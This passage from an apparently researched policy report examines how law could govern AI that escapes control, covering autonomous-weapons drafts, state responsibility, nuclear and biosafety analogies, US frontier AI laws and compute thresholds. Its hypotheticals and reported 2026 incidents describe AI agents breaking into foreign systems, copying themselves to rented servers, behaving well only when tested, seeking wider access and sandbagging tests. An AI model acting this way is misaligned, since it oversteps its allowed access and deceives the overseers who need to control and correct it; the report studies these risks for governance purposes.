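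The fullest public version of the rules themselves is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025 that the September elements have since replaced. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, or that nobody can use lawfully for any other reason. It would also prohibit the use of a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Armies could use all other autonomous weapons, but only with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft lists ways of keeping that control, among them:

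- limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
- making sure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission without a person, including by learning as it goes;
- making sure that people can switch it off in time, or that it disables itself;
- having a person assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.

Under the draft, states should also review a weapon again after any change that significantly affects how it selects targets or its likely effects. That would answer the objection to one-time reviews fairly well for updates that engineers install. For a weapon that changes itself, the draft relies on the second item in the list, which is meant to prevent such changes.

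Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the December draft had dropped an earlier call for effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible. The group removed more text in September. Austria complained at preparatory talks a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

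### Is human control already the law?

The main legal dispute is whether human control is a new duty or only a way of meeting existing ones. Turkey stated for the record that the September text sets no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant human control at every phase of use. Russia said human control matters but each state should choose its own methods, and it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

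Others also start from existing law but reach a very different conclusion. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, has considered a proposal for states to recognise that current law already prohibits weapons that select and kill people without meaningful human control. If that is right, starting from existing law, as Russia does, leads to a ban that Russia opposes. The group's chair was more cautious and, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, moved the passage on human control from the draft's section on existing law to its section on duties specific to autonomous weapons.

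In a working paper, Sari (2026) argues more precisely that attackers' duty to verify their targets concerns the actual person or object under attack. An officer who launches a drone to look for tanks doesn't yet know which objects it will find, or whether they will be tanks, so she cannot complete the verification at launch. A person or machine has to finish it later. Sari does not conclude that a human must do all of it. He divides the task into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law and singling it out, and then asks which parts people do and which parts machines do in two types of system.

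This makes the claim that existing law is sufficient look weaker in practice than in principle. The duty is old and clear, but two armies could accept it and still disagree about whether a machine may carry it out. Some of the proposed additions would settle such disagreements with simpler rules. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that acts as guardian of humanitarian law, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. A tank qualifies, but a school that troops have occupied does not, because it is military only while they use it. A reviewer could apply such a rule without predicting how well a machine will judge intentions.

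### When a state answers for its machines

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the general rules of state responsibility. Courts treat most of them as binding customary law. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. It must then stop the conduct if it is continuing, offer assurances against repetition where the circumstances call for them, and repair the damage. Nobody has to prove guilty intent unless the particular obligation requires it.

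States act through organs, such as ministries, police forces and armies. Under Article 7 of the Commission's rules, a state is responsible for an organ acting in its official capacity even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. In 1914 two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, Jean-Baptiste Caire, and shot him when he couldn't pay. Nobody had ordered this, but a claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that the army had given them.

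This rule is hard to apply to an AI system because an organ is a person or an entity, the Commission's commentary refers to natural and legal persons, and an AI system is neither. The rule would otherwise suit AI well, since it makes disobedience irrelevant and an AI system that pursues its own aim is in a sense disobedient.

The usual answer is that a state can be responsible for what a machine does without the machine counting as an organ of the state. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that AI raises no unique issue for state responsibility, because a commander has to authorise the use of any weapon and the state answers for the commander. Her example is an army base with an automated defence system that looks for armed people who approach and behave in a hostile way. Villagers fleeing an attack approach in the dark, carrying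 machetes for protection, and ignore the warnings. In one version, human sentries wrongly confirm the threat and the commander authorises fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without human approval. On her argument, the state is responsible in both cases because its army fielded the system.

Pacholska suggests treating weapons that could change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework as agents of the state, much like state organs. She notes that such weapons did not exist when she wrote and that many military experts considered them fantasy. Other scholars have argued that a state could not be responsible for a fully autonomous machine without direct and effective control over it.

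The difference between the two routes is clearer outside combat. Suppose an army tells an AI agent to keep spare parts in stock, and the agent breaks into a foreign supplier's computers to move the army's order up the queue. If the agent is only a tool, a tribunal has to find the wrongful conduct in a human decision, and the only decision may have been to install logistics software. If the tribunal treats the agent like a state organ, the case resembles Caire's because the agent was doing the army's work with the army's accounts, so the state is responsible for the break-in.

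Suppose a state's AI agent copies itself to rented servers abroad and starts stealing computing time for a purpose nobody can identify. A state is not responsible for what a soldier does purely as a private person. But an AI agent has no private capacity, so either everything it does is official or at some point it stops acting for the state. No tribunal has decided which. The first answer seems better, because the second would let a state escape responsibility by losing control more completely.

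A government might also plead *force majeure*, meaning that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to keep its obligation. The defence fails if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. A government would therefore have trouble using this defence if it had seen the agent ignore limits in testing, but would have a better case if careful testing had shown no such behaviour.

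Breach is often harder to prove than attribution. Pacholska notes that lawyers still disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake that kills civilians violates the rule against attacking them. Some read the rule as objective, so any such attack breaks it. She finds modest support in practice for the view that such a mistake does not break the rule, including a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission. If an honest mistake is a defence, it is hard to apply to the autonomous version of her example, because the machine has no honest beliefs. A court would presumably ask whether the commander reasonably believed that the system would tell villagers from fighters, and the answer would depend on how the system had been tested.

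States rarely let a court decide such questions. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran sued, and the United States settled in 1996, agreeing to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability, so the court never ruled on the mistake.

Outside war, it may be unclear which rule the machine's conduct would have broken. Governments disagree about whether an intrusion into foreign computers that does no damage violates the other state's sovereignty, and Britain has argued since 2018 that current law contains no specific rule against such intrusions. The spare-parts agent might therefore commit an act that is attributable to its state but not wrongful.

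### Private companies and due diligence

Companies build and run the most capable AI systems, and a state is not normally responsible for a company's conduct unless it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own. Funding a developer or buying its products is not enough to make a state responsible. In most cases a victim state would have to argue that the other government breached its own duty of due diligence.

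The classic case began in 1946, when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched that coast so closely that it must have known about the mines, and Albania had warned nobody. A state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states, and a court can infer that knowledge from the circumstances.

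Later cases added that a state need not guarantee success. Judges expect more of a state when the activity is more dangerous, and the standard can rise as scientific knowledge improves.

Suppose a freight company's AI agent, running in one country, disables the computers of a port in another. The company's government probably did not foresee the specific agent or port, but it would be odd to require that, since nobody expects a regulator of chemical plants to predict which valve will fail. It matters more whether the government knew, or should have known, that such agents sometimes break into systems without instructions. After the public incidents of 2026, a government with a large AI industry could hardly deny that it knew or should have known.

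What the government should have done is much less settled. A reasonable minimum might be a law that makes developers test for such behaviour, a regulator with the staff to check, a duty to report incidents, and the power to order a shutdown. Once it learned of the attack, the government would also have to act promptly and warn the other country. If the government had done all this and the attack had still succeeded, it would have met its duty. The port would then have no claim against any state, though it could still sue the company.

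In *International Law for a Fragile World*, Sayapin argues that responsibility after a breach comes too late when harm is irreversible. He would make due diligence stricter by requiring continuous risk management and compulsory assessments before companies deploy high-impact AI. Boutin similarly argues that a state should answer for failing to build its legal obligations into military AI systems during development. Sayapin's proposal is closer to what would be needed to address loss of control, but he presents it as a reform. States dispute whether even the ordinary duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace. Israel, for example, said in 2020 that it had not seen enough state practice to show that the duty applies there.

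### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004, when he asked who could fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. In the debate over weapons, the gap usually concerns individual criminal guilt. A war crime normally requires intent and knowledge. If an autonomous weapon attacks villagers, the programmer may not have intended the attack, the commander may not have expected it, and the machine cannot be guilty of anything. The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't help much, because it punishes commanders for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and a machine doesn't commit crimes.

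*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022) describes the problem more exactly. A person who uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians is as guilty as one who uses a rifle. Cases of risk-taking are harder because lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Responsibility may also be spread among designers, buyers, testers and officers who each contributed a little. Investigators may be unable to reconstruct why the software acted as it did, although its logs could sometimes provide better evidence than human witnesses.

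A numerical example makes the recklessness problem clearer. An officer knows that a weapon mistakenly attacks civilians in 1% of its attacks. For any single attack, she can truthfully say that she expected it to go well. If she orders 500 attacks, the chance of at least one such mistake is over 99%, and she should expect about five. It is unclear whether she "knew" that she would kill civilians. A prosecutor would have to persuade the court to look at the whole campaign, and the officer could reply that ordinary artillery also misses at a known rate.

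Pacholska's reply is partly persuasive, because the responsibility gap in war predates AI. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. No autonomous weapon was involved. The US military found a series of human and technical errors and disciplined 16 of its members, but prosecuted none, saying they had not known they were attacking a hospital. Pacholska accepts that a gap exists but says most commentators misidentify its cause. She blames older weaknesses in humanitarian law, including its unclear treatment of mistakes.

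She is right that a state can be held responsible even when no individual can be convicted, but this is a poor substitute for criminal liability. Taxpayers fund the compensation, often years later, and the officer who took the risk may keep her post. Autonomy also seems likely to widen the existing liability gap, since it moves more fatal judgements away from anyone who could have had a guilty mind. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. This is close to correct for criminal law, though legislatures could also narrow the gap by making it an offence to field a weapon recklessly.

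When an AI system acts on its own aims, the two arguments also apply to different defendants, so both can be true. A state might owe compensation for what its spare-parts agent did even if no individual was guilty of a crime.

### Civilian systems that gain power

All of this law depends on an event, such as an attack, an intrusion or serious damage abroad. Power-seeking may produce no such event for a long time. The bank's payments agent, with its spare administrator accounts, is not a weapon, so no state has to review it under Article 36. There is no armed conflict, so humanitarian law does not apply. Nobody in another country has suffered harm, so no foreign government has a claim. The draft rules on autonomous weapons would require a person to be involved before a drone significantly changed its mission, and a way to switch the drone off. Both rules would be sensible for the bank's agent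 too, but they would apply only to weapons.

The remedies also depend on someone still being in control of the system. A state must stop a continuing wrong, but it may be unable to if the wrong is an AI system running on thousands of machines in other countries. It would still owe compensation. Due diligence is the part of this law best suited to prevention, because a government can breach it through carelessness before it loses control of a system. But this duty protects other states, and a government that lets a company's system gain power entirely within its own borders may owe them nothing until the danger to them becomes foreseeable.

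## The case for containment and accident rules instead of weapons rules

Rules for dangerous laboratories and nuclear plants apply before anything has gone wrong and whether or not anyone means harm, unlike most of the law on weapons and state responsibility. Supporters of containment want to govern advanced AI the same way, and their argument starts with the differences between AI and a bomb.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

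*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the usual objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and private companies build most of it. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destructive power of nuclear weapons was clear after Hiroshima.

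McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, adds that many AI tools, unlike a good nuclear weapon, are easy to copy once somebody has paid for the original work. He also argues that the scientists who shaped nuclear arms control mostly worked on government programmes, while AI specialists are closer to commercial interests, and the money at stake might distort their advice on safety.

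An AI system may act without a user, whereas a bomb does nothing until somebody uses it. This difference matters most here, but it is not among the main ones Hatz lists. McNamara comes closer to it when he reports the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's argument that control is a useful step towards almost any goal because power makes tasks easier to complete. If Hinton is right, there will sometimes be no person with bad intentions for a rule to target.

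Both authors see some value in the nuclear comparison. Hatz argues that we can learn from it even where the two technologies differ. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one account she reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Anyone drafting an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead can expect a similar rejection. She also thinks the plan makes bold proposals for AI easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered a very bold one for nuclear technology.

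McNamara thinks the stigma attached to acquiring nuclear weapons could carry over to the most dangerous uses of AI. He also recommends a Cold War idea called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, in which one power keeps taking voluntary steps to reduce risk until others respond. He suggests that the European Union might go first, since it is behind in AI and less interested in military advantage.

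Some critics of arms control would probably dislike containment and accident rules too. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could amplify a state's power. That potential power gives governments a reason to resist any limit on how much AI they have. This objection applies less to accident rules because a country can adopt them and still build as much AI as it likes, though perhaps more slowly.

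Several works in Hatz's review compare AI to nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons. She finds this group quite optimistic. Its central idea is "affirmative safety": a developer must show that certain risks are below a set threshold before it goes ahead, so the regulator doesn't have to prove danger first. Some of these works also borrow from nuclear liability law, which requires a plant's operator to carry insurance and pay for an accident, so victims don't have to work out which supplier or engineer was to blame.

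### How laboratories contain pathogens

American laboratories follow a government manual that sets four biosafety levels. At level 1, students can work on an open bench with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 2 is for microbes such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for anything likely to splash or spray. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease through the air, such as tuberculosis, so the room has two sets of self-closing doors and air flows inwards. Level 4, which Ebola requires, adds sealed suits and airlocks.

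Laboratory staff choose a biosafety level by asking how the microbe spreads, how ill it makes people, whether a treatment exists and what work they plan to do with the microbe. If they receive a close relative of a level 4 virus, they keep it at level 4 until they have enough data to justify moving it down. In 2023 Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on this system, with stricter precautions for more capable models.

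Containment rules are based on the assumption that careful people make mistakes. In 2004 two researchers at China's national virology institute in Beijing caught SARS. Investigators blamed a batch of virus that staff had taken out of the high-security laboratory because they believed they had killed it. Nine people fell ill, and the mother of one researcher died.

The most dangerous microbes and toxins also appear on a federal list of more than sixty "select agents". A laboratory that wants to keep one has to register, keep an inventory, accept inspections and let the FBI check everyone with access. It must immediately report a theft, a loss or a release, even a release that makes nobody ill.

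Other rules cover experiments whose results would be dangerous. In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve this ability in nature. Critics worried about an accident and about somebody copying the method. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out key details, then dropped the request after the teams revised the papers.

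The US government's 2024 policy on dual-use research is meant to identify risky projects before they start. Researchers first assess their own plans, and a committee at their institution checks the assessment. If the work falls under the policy, the funding agency must approve a plan to reduce the risk. Experiments that could make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous also need review by the federal department.

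On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, a deadline the office missed. He also suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" work, which makes a pathogen more harmful or more contagious, and said violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

These rules depend heavily on federal money, which is a serious weakness in a model for AI. A university that breaks the research policy can lose its grants, but a private laboratory with no federal grants has little to lose. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, found an unlicensed private laboratory in a supposedly empty warehouse after noticing a garden hose sticking out of the building. The laboratory held thousands of vials, some labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens. Leading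 AI developers are also private companies, so similar rules for AI would need a law that covers those companies directly.

### Early warning of nuclear accidents

Laboratory rules are meant to contain a hazard, and a different set of rules applies once it has escaped. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than a thousand kilometres away, and staff there worked out that the contamination had come from outside. Moscow announced the accident that evening.

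States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it came into force a month later. A member that has an accident with a possible release across borders must "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. It must then supply the time, place and nature of the accident, the likely cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather, and any protective measures. The duty covers private plants as well as government ones, and it applies even if nobody did anything wrong.

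By McNamara's count, a working non-proliferation treaty came about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons. Governments agreed far more quickly to notify each other of nuclear accidents, partly because Chernobyl had frightened them and partly because no government had to give up a reactor.

An AI version would be fairly easy to draft. A government that learned of an escaped model would tell others which model it was, what it could do, how many copies were running, which accounts and network addresses they used, and how to block them. The last item would be the most useful, because a country can't search its data centres for a model it can't recognise.

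Getting governments to use the convention would be harder. It has no fines, and its record suggests that a state that wants to hide an accident may not report it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak plant in Russia, but Russia denied responsibility and no state ever reported an accident. No similar monitoring would detect a model that copied itself abroad, so its home government could hide the incident for longer.

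### How far AI resembles a pathogen

A bomb explodes once, where somebody put it, but an escaped virus makes more of itself, and an AI model with access to its own weights might do the same. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example would need a little over two hours to copy itself to another server. If the original and every copy kept copying themselves at that speed, there would be 1,024 of them after ten rounds, in less than a day.

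The same calculation shows one way AI is easier to contain than a virus. Each of those copies needs about 16 H100 chips, so a thousand of them would need more than 16,000. Unlike a virus, which can spread wherever people gather, a large model can spread only to expensive machines that somebody owns. Cloud companies that check their customers and watch for stolen accounts would therefore help contain AI roughly as quarantine helps contain disease. A smaller model would be harder to contain this way because it could run on far more machines.

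Pathogen rules also apply regardless of intent. When SARS escaped in Beijing, the leak alone was enough reason to shut the laboratory. The same approach suits the 2026 incidents at Anthropic. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. A safety inspector could treat these as leaks and examine the barrier that failed, while researchers separately debated what the models had been trying to do.

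Unlike an AI system, however, a pathogen cannot plan. Viruses evolve resistance to drugs, but they can't study a building to find the weakest door, so an air filter that stops a virus will keep stopping it unless the filter breaks. An AI system might behave well while it thinks it is being tested, search the network for a badly configured server, or persuade an engineer that it needs wider access. A prison is a closer comparison in this respect, because its guards have to assume that an inmate is studying their routine.

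Checks that work on microbes may not work on AI models. Laboratories test steam sterilisers with strips of very hardy bacterial spores. If the spores die, staff can be confident that everything else in the machine died too. AI developers have no comparable test to confirm that they have deleted every copy of a model, or that retraining has removed an unwanted aim rather than just taught the model to hide it.

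Containment also sacrifices much more usefulness when the contained thing is a product. Scientists can study Ebola without letting it leave the lab, but customers want an AI agent that can read their email, spend their money and change their software, and each of those permissions weakens the containment. Strict isolation makes sense for a new model during training and testing, but it can't continue once the model has to do tasks such as booking flights.

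Better precautions may also encourage people to take more chances. Hatz describes one model of technology races in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because developers feel able to release less mature systems sooner. Similarly, a company that trusts its barriers may put a more dangerous model behind them. This is a good reason to base the required level of containment on what the model can do, as biosafety rules do for microbes, and to have someone other than the developer set it.

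### What the law now requires of AI developers

Lawmakers have started to write accident rules for AI, although they seldom call them that. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois use the same basic template. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. These companies must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents.

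The shared template covers both misuse and loss of control. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: (1) giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction; (2) acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human"; or (3) evading the control of its developer or user. The second and third cases don't require any person to have intended harm.

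California's law, in force since January 2026, also covers models that a company uses only internally, which export controls do not. The safety plan must address the risk that such a model will evade oversight. The largest developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, its safety plans match California's, and its incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says developers must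 report once they reasonably believe an incident has happened, and that their fees will fund a new oversight office.

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, requires an audit every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report.

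The European Union's code of practice names loss of control as a systemic risk, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. For a model on the European market, the code calls for developers to assess risks throughout its life, including before release. The Act mostly doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

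The White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Mascellino lists its four layers: internal controls during training and deployment, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also promise to ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. That promise comes close to describing a loss of control, although the published commitments don't use the term. President Trump described the deal as "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the government announced no means of enforcement.

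Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December the companies agreed to appoint internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

| Measure | Is loss of control named? | Is purely internal use covered? | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
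|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, as evading control | Yes | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code and AI Act | Yes | Only in part | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
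| White House accord | No, but unintended hacking is | Yes, through controls during training | None | None |

The dollar figure for California comes from BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002%, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. The American fines are unlikely to change a large developer's plans by themselves, though a public finding that it broke its own safety plan might worry customers and insurers.

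A more serious weakness is the definition of an incident. In California and Illinois, losing control of a model or having its weights taken without permission counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server and then does nothing for a month. Its developer would probably have to report this only if the model had deceived the developer to get past its controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The European code is better here because its five-day deadline covers weights that leave the company, including when the model itself takes them out.

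A laboratory that lost a vial of a listed pathogen would have to report it at once, even if nobody had fallen ill. AI regulators have even more reason to require early reports if copies of a model can multiply within hours. California's 15-day deadline allows time for a careful account of what went wrong, but it is much too long for anyone who could help stop it. Lawmakers could fix most of this by making any unauthorised copying of weights reportable, whether or not anyone is hurt.

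These duties would not cover the bank's payments agent either, because nobody has been injured and the agent deceived the bank, while the laws cover deception of the developer. These state laws do not require a hospital or bank that runs an AI agent to report what it sees, although a member of the public may submit a report.

Independent audits help less than they might seem to. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has met its legal duties, which largely means following a safety plan that the company wrote itself. In nuclear power, the regulator has its own safety standards, and a plant that doesn't meet them can't operate. None of the three state laws sets a maximum acceptable risk or requires a licence before training. They require some of the records that affirmative safety would need, but they don't give regulators the power to refuse approval.

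### Foreign developers and state projects

A law can bind companies based outside the place that passed it. The European AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Illinois bill forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. A foreign company that wants American or European customers therefore has to follow the rules there, much as a foreign airline has to meet local safety standards before it can land. This partly answers the objection that an accident anywhere could affect everyone, while a California or EU law applies only within its own borders.

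This works only on companies that want those customers and are large enough for the rules to cover. Training DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about one twenty-fifth of the computation set as the American threshold. A developer that stays below the threshold, or publishes its weights and sells nothing abroad, has little reason to care about a fine in Illinois.

Even so, accident rules, unlike weapons limits, do some good when only one country adopts them. A country that fits filters to its laboratories is safer whatever its neighbours do, whereas scrapping its missiles alone would make it weaker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three countries each have one advanced AI project, and each project has a 2% chance a year of a serious escape. The chance of at least one escape in a year is then about 5.9%. If one country halves its own risk, the total falls to about 4.9%, and if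 all three do so, it falls to about 3%. A government might therefore reasonably start alone and still want other countries to adopt the same rules.

It would then have an interest in making its rivals' projects safer too. During and after the Cold War, American experts discussed nuclear safety with their Soviet, Russian and Chinese counterparts. A study in Hatz's review found that sharing more complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing AI safety work is likely to carry the same risk. A general method for testing models would be easy to share, but a detailed account of how a model escaped might reveal how to build that model.

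The objection is strongest for governments' own projects. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government. The Illinois bill applies to "persons", which it defines as individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies. The European AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry that trained a model in its own data centre could lose control of the model without breaking any of these laws.

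The 1986 nuclear convention covers governments more fully, because its members are states and the duty to warn extends to their own reactors. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary under the convention, but all five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would report those too. Governments could make a similar declaration about secret AI projects, since they can promise to warn others of an escape without first admitting that a project exists.

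## Whether limits on AI can be measured and verified

A government can promise to warn others of an accident without allowing inspections. If governments agree to limit AI development, however, each will want to verify that the others comply, because complying puts a country at a disadvantage against a rival that cheats. How well they can verify compliance depends on which quantity the agreement limits.

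### What a limit could count

Chips are the easiest thing to count, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather. The amount of computation used to train a model is a closer measure of the danger, and an inspector can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their working speed and the time they ran.

The properties of an AI system that are easiest to measure are generally the least useful for judging how dangerous it is. Model weights identify a system exactly. An inspector can put the file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. A matching fingerprint proves that a company holds the model it registered, but it can't prove that nobody has another copy. Test scores measure ability more directly, though a developer that wants a low score can train a model to fail. People care most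 about behaviour, which is the hardest to check because it includes what a system would do in untested situations.

Most laws and proposals use training computation as their measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives the usual reasons: people can measure it, large amounts are hard to hide, governments can deny it to others, and few companies make the chips. It also notes that developers do not always disclose, or even track, exactly how much computation they use.

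Laws and proposals differ widely on the compute threshold. The European AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations and the American state laws use 10²⁶. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Only four include figures, and the thresholds for their outright bans range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

Two of the four also cap how fast a cluster of chips may calculate. The plan listed under Miotti's name forbids training runs above 10²⁷ operations and clusters faster than 10¹⁹ operations a second. Even at the maximum speed, a cluster would need more than three years to exceed the training limit. The speed cap therefore gives inspectors warning time, much as the slow conversion of low-enriched uranium into weapons material does.

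### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Compute thresholds use the amount of computation as a proxy for an AI system's ability. This proxy becomes less reliable as better training methods and cleaner data let developers reach the same ability with less computation.

Estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given performance falls vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that it halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the fall at several times a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its 60-fold estimate by tracking the models that achieved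 each level of ability with the least computation so far.

The table assumes that training a model with some worrying ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and projects how soon less computation would be enough. Its last column assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. This is lower than the round 10¹⁵ used in the earlier examples, which is close to the chip's peak, because chips spend much of a long training run waiting for data.

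| Yearly fall in computation needed | Until 10²⁵ is enough | Until 10²⁴ is enough | Until 16 H100s could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 2.3 years | 4.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months | 18 months |

MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep at most 16 H100s outside a monitored building. On these figures, inspectors might have either six years or a year and a half before a cluster of that size could train the worrying model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, uses a range of 3-fold to 60-fold and concludes that control through computation would probably become infeasible at some point if this progress continued.

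The last column may be too pessimistic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. Over a decade in which developers of large models became thousands of times more efficient, the gain at 10¹⁶ operations may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. Sixteen H100s running for a year perform far more than 10¹⁶ operations, so their gain may be larger than that, but a small developer probably still gains less from each discovery than a large one. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the progress comes from better data. If so, MIRI's proposed ban on research into efficient algorithms would miss much of the progress, and a treaty seems unlikely to ban work such as cleaning up a dataset.

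The erosion of a fixed computation threshold matters less for the leading developers. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues, so those runs stay above any fixed threshold. The models that fall below it are roughly as capable as the leaders' models from a few years earlier. Governments can leave them unregulated if those older models were harmless, but if they were dangerous, governments have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction brings more companies and universities under inspection.

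Developers can also get round a threshold without waiting for better algorithms. A model can improve its answers by reasoning for longer or making many attempts and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts. None of the existing thresholds it reviews imposes duties based on the computation used to run a model. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

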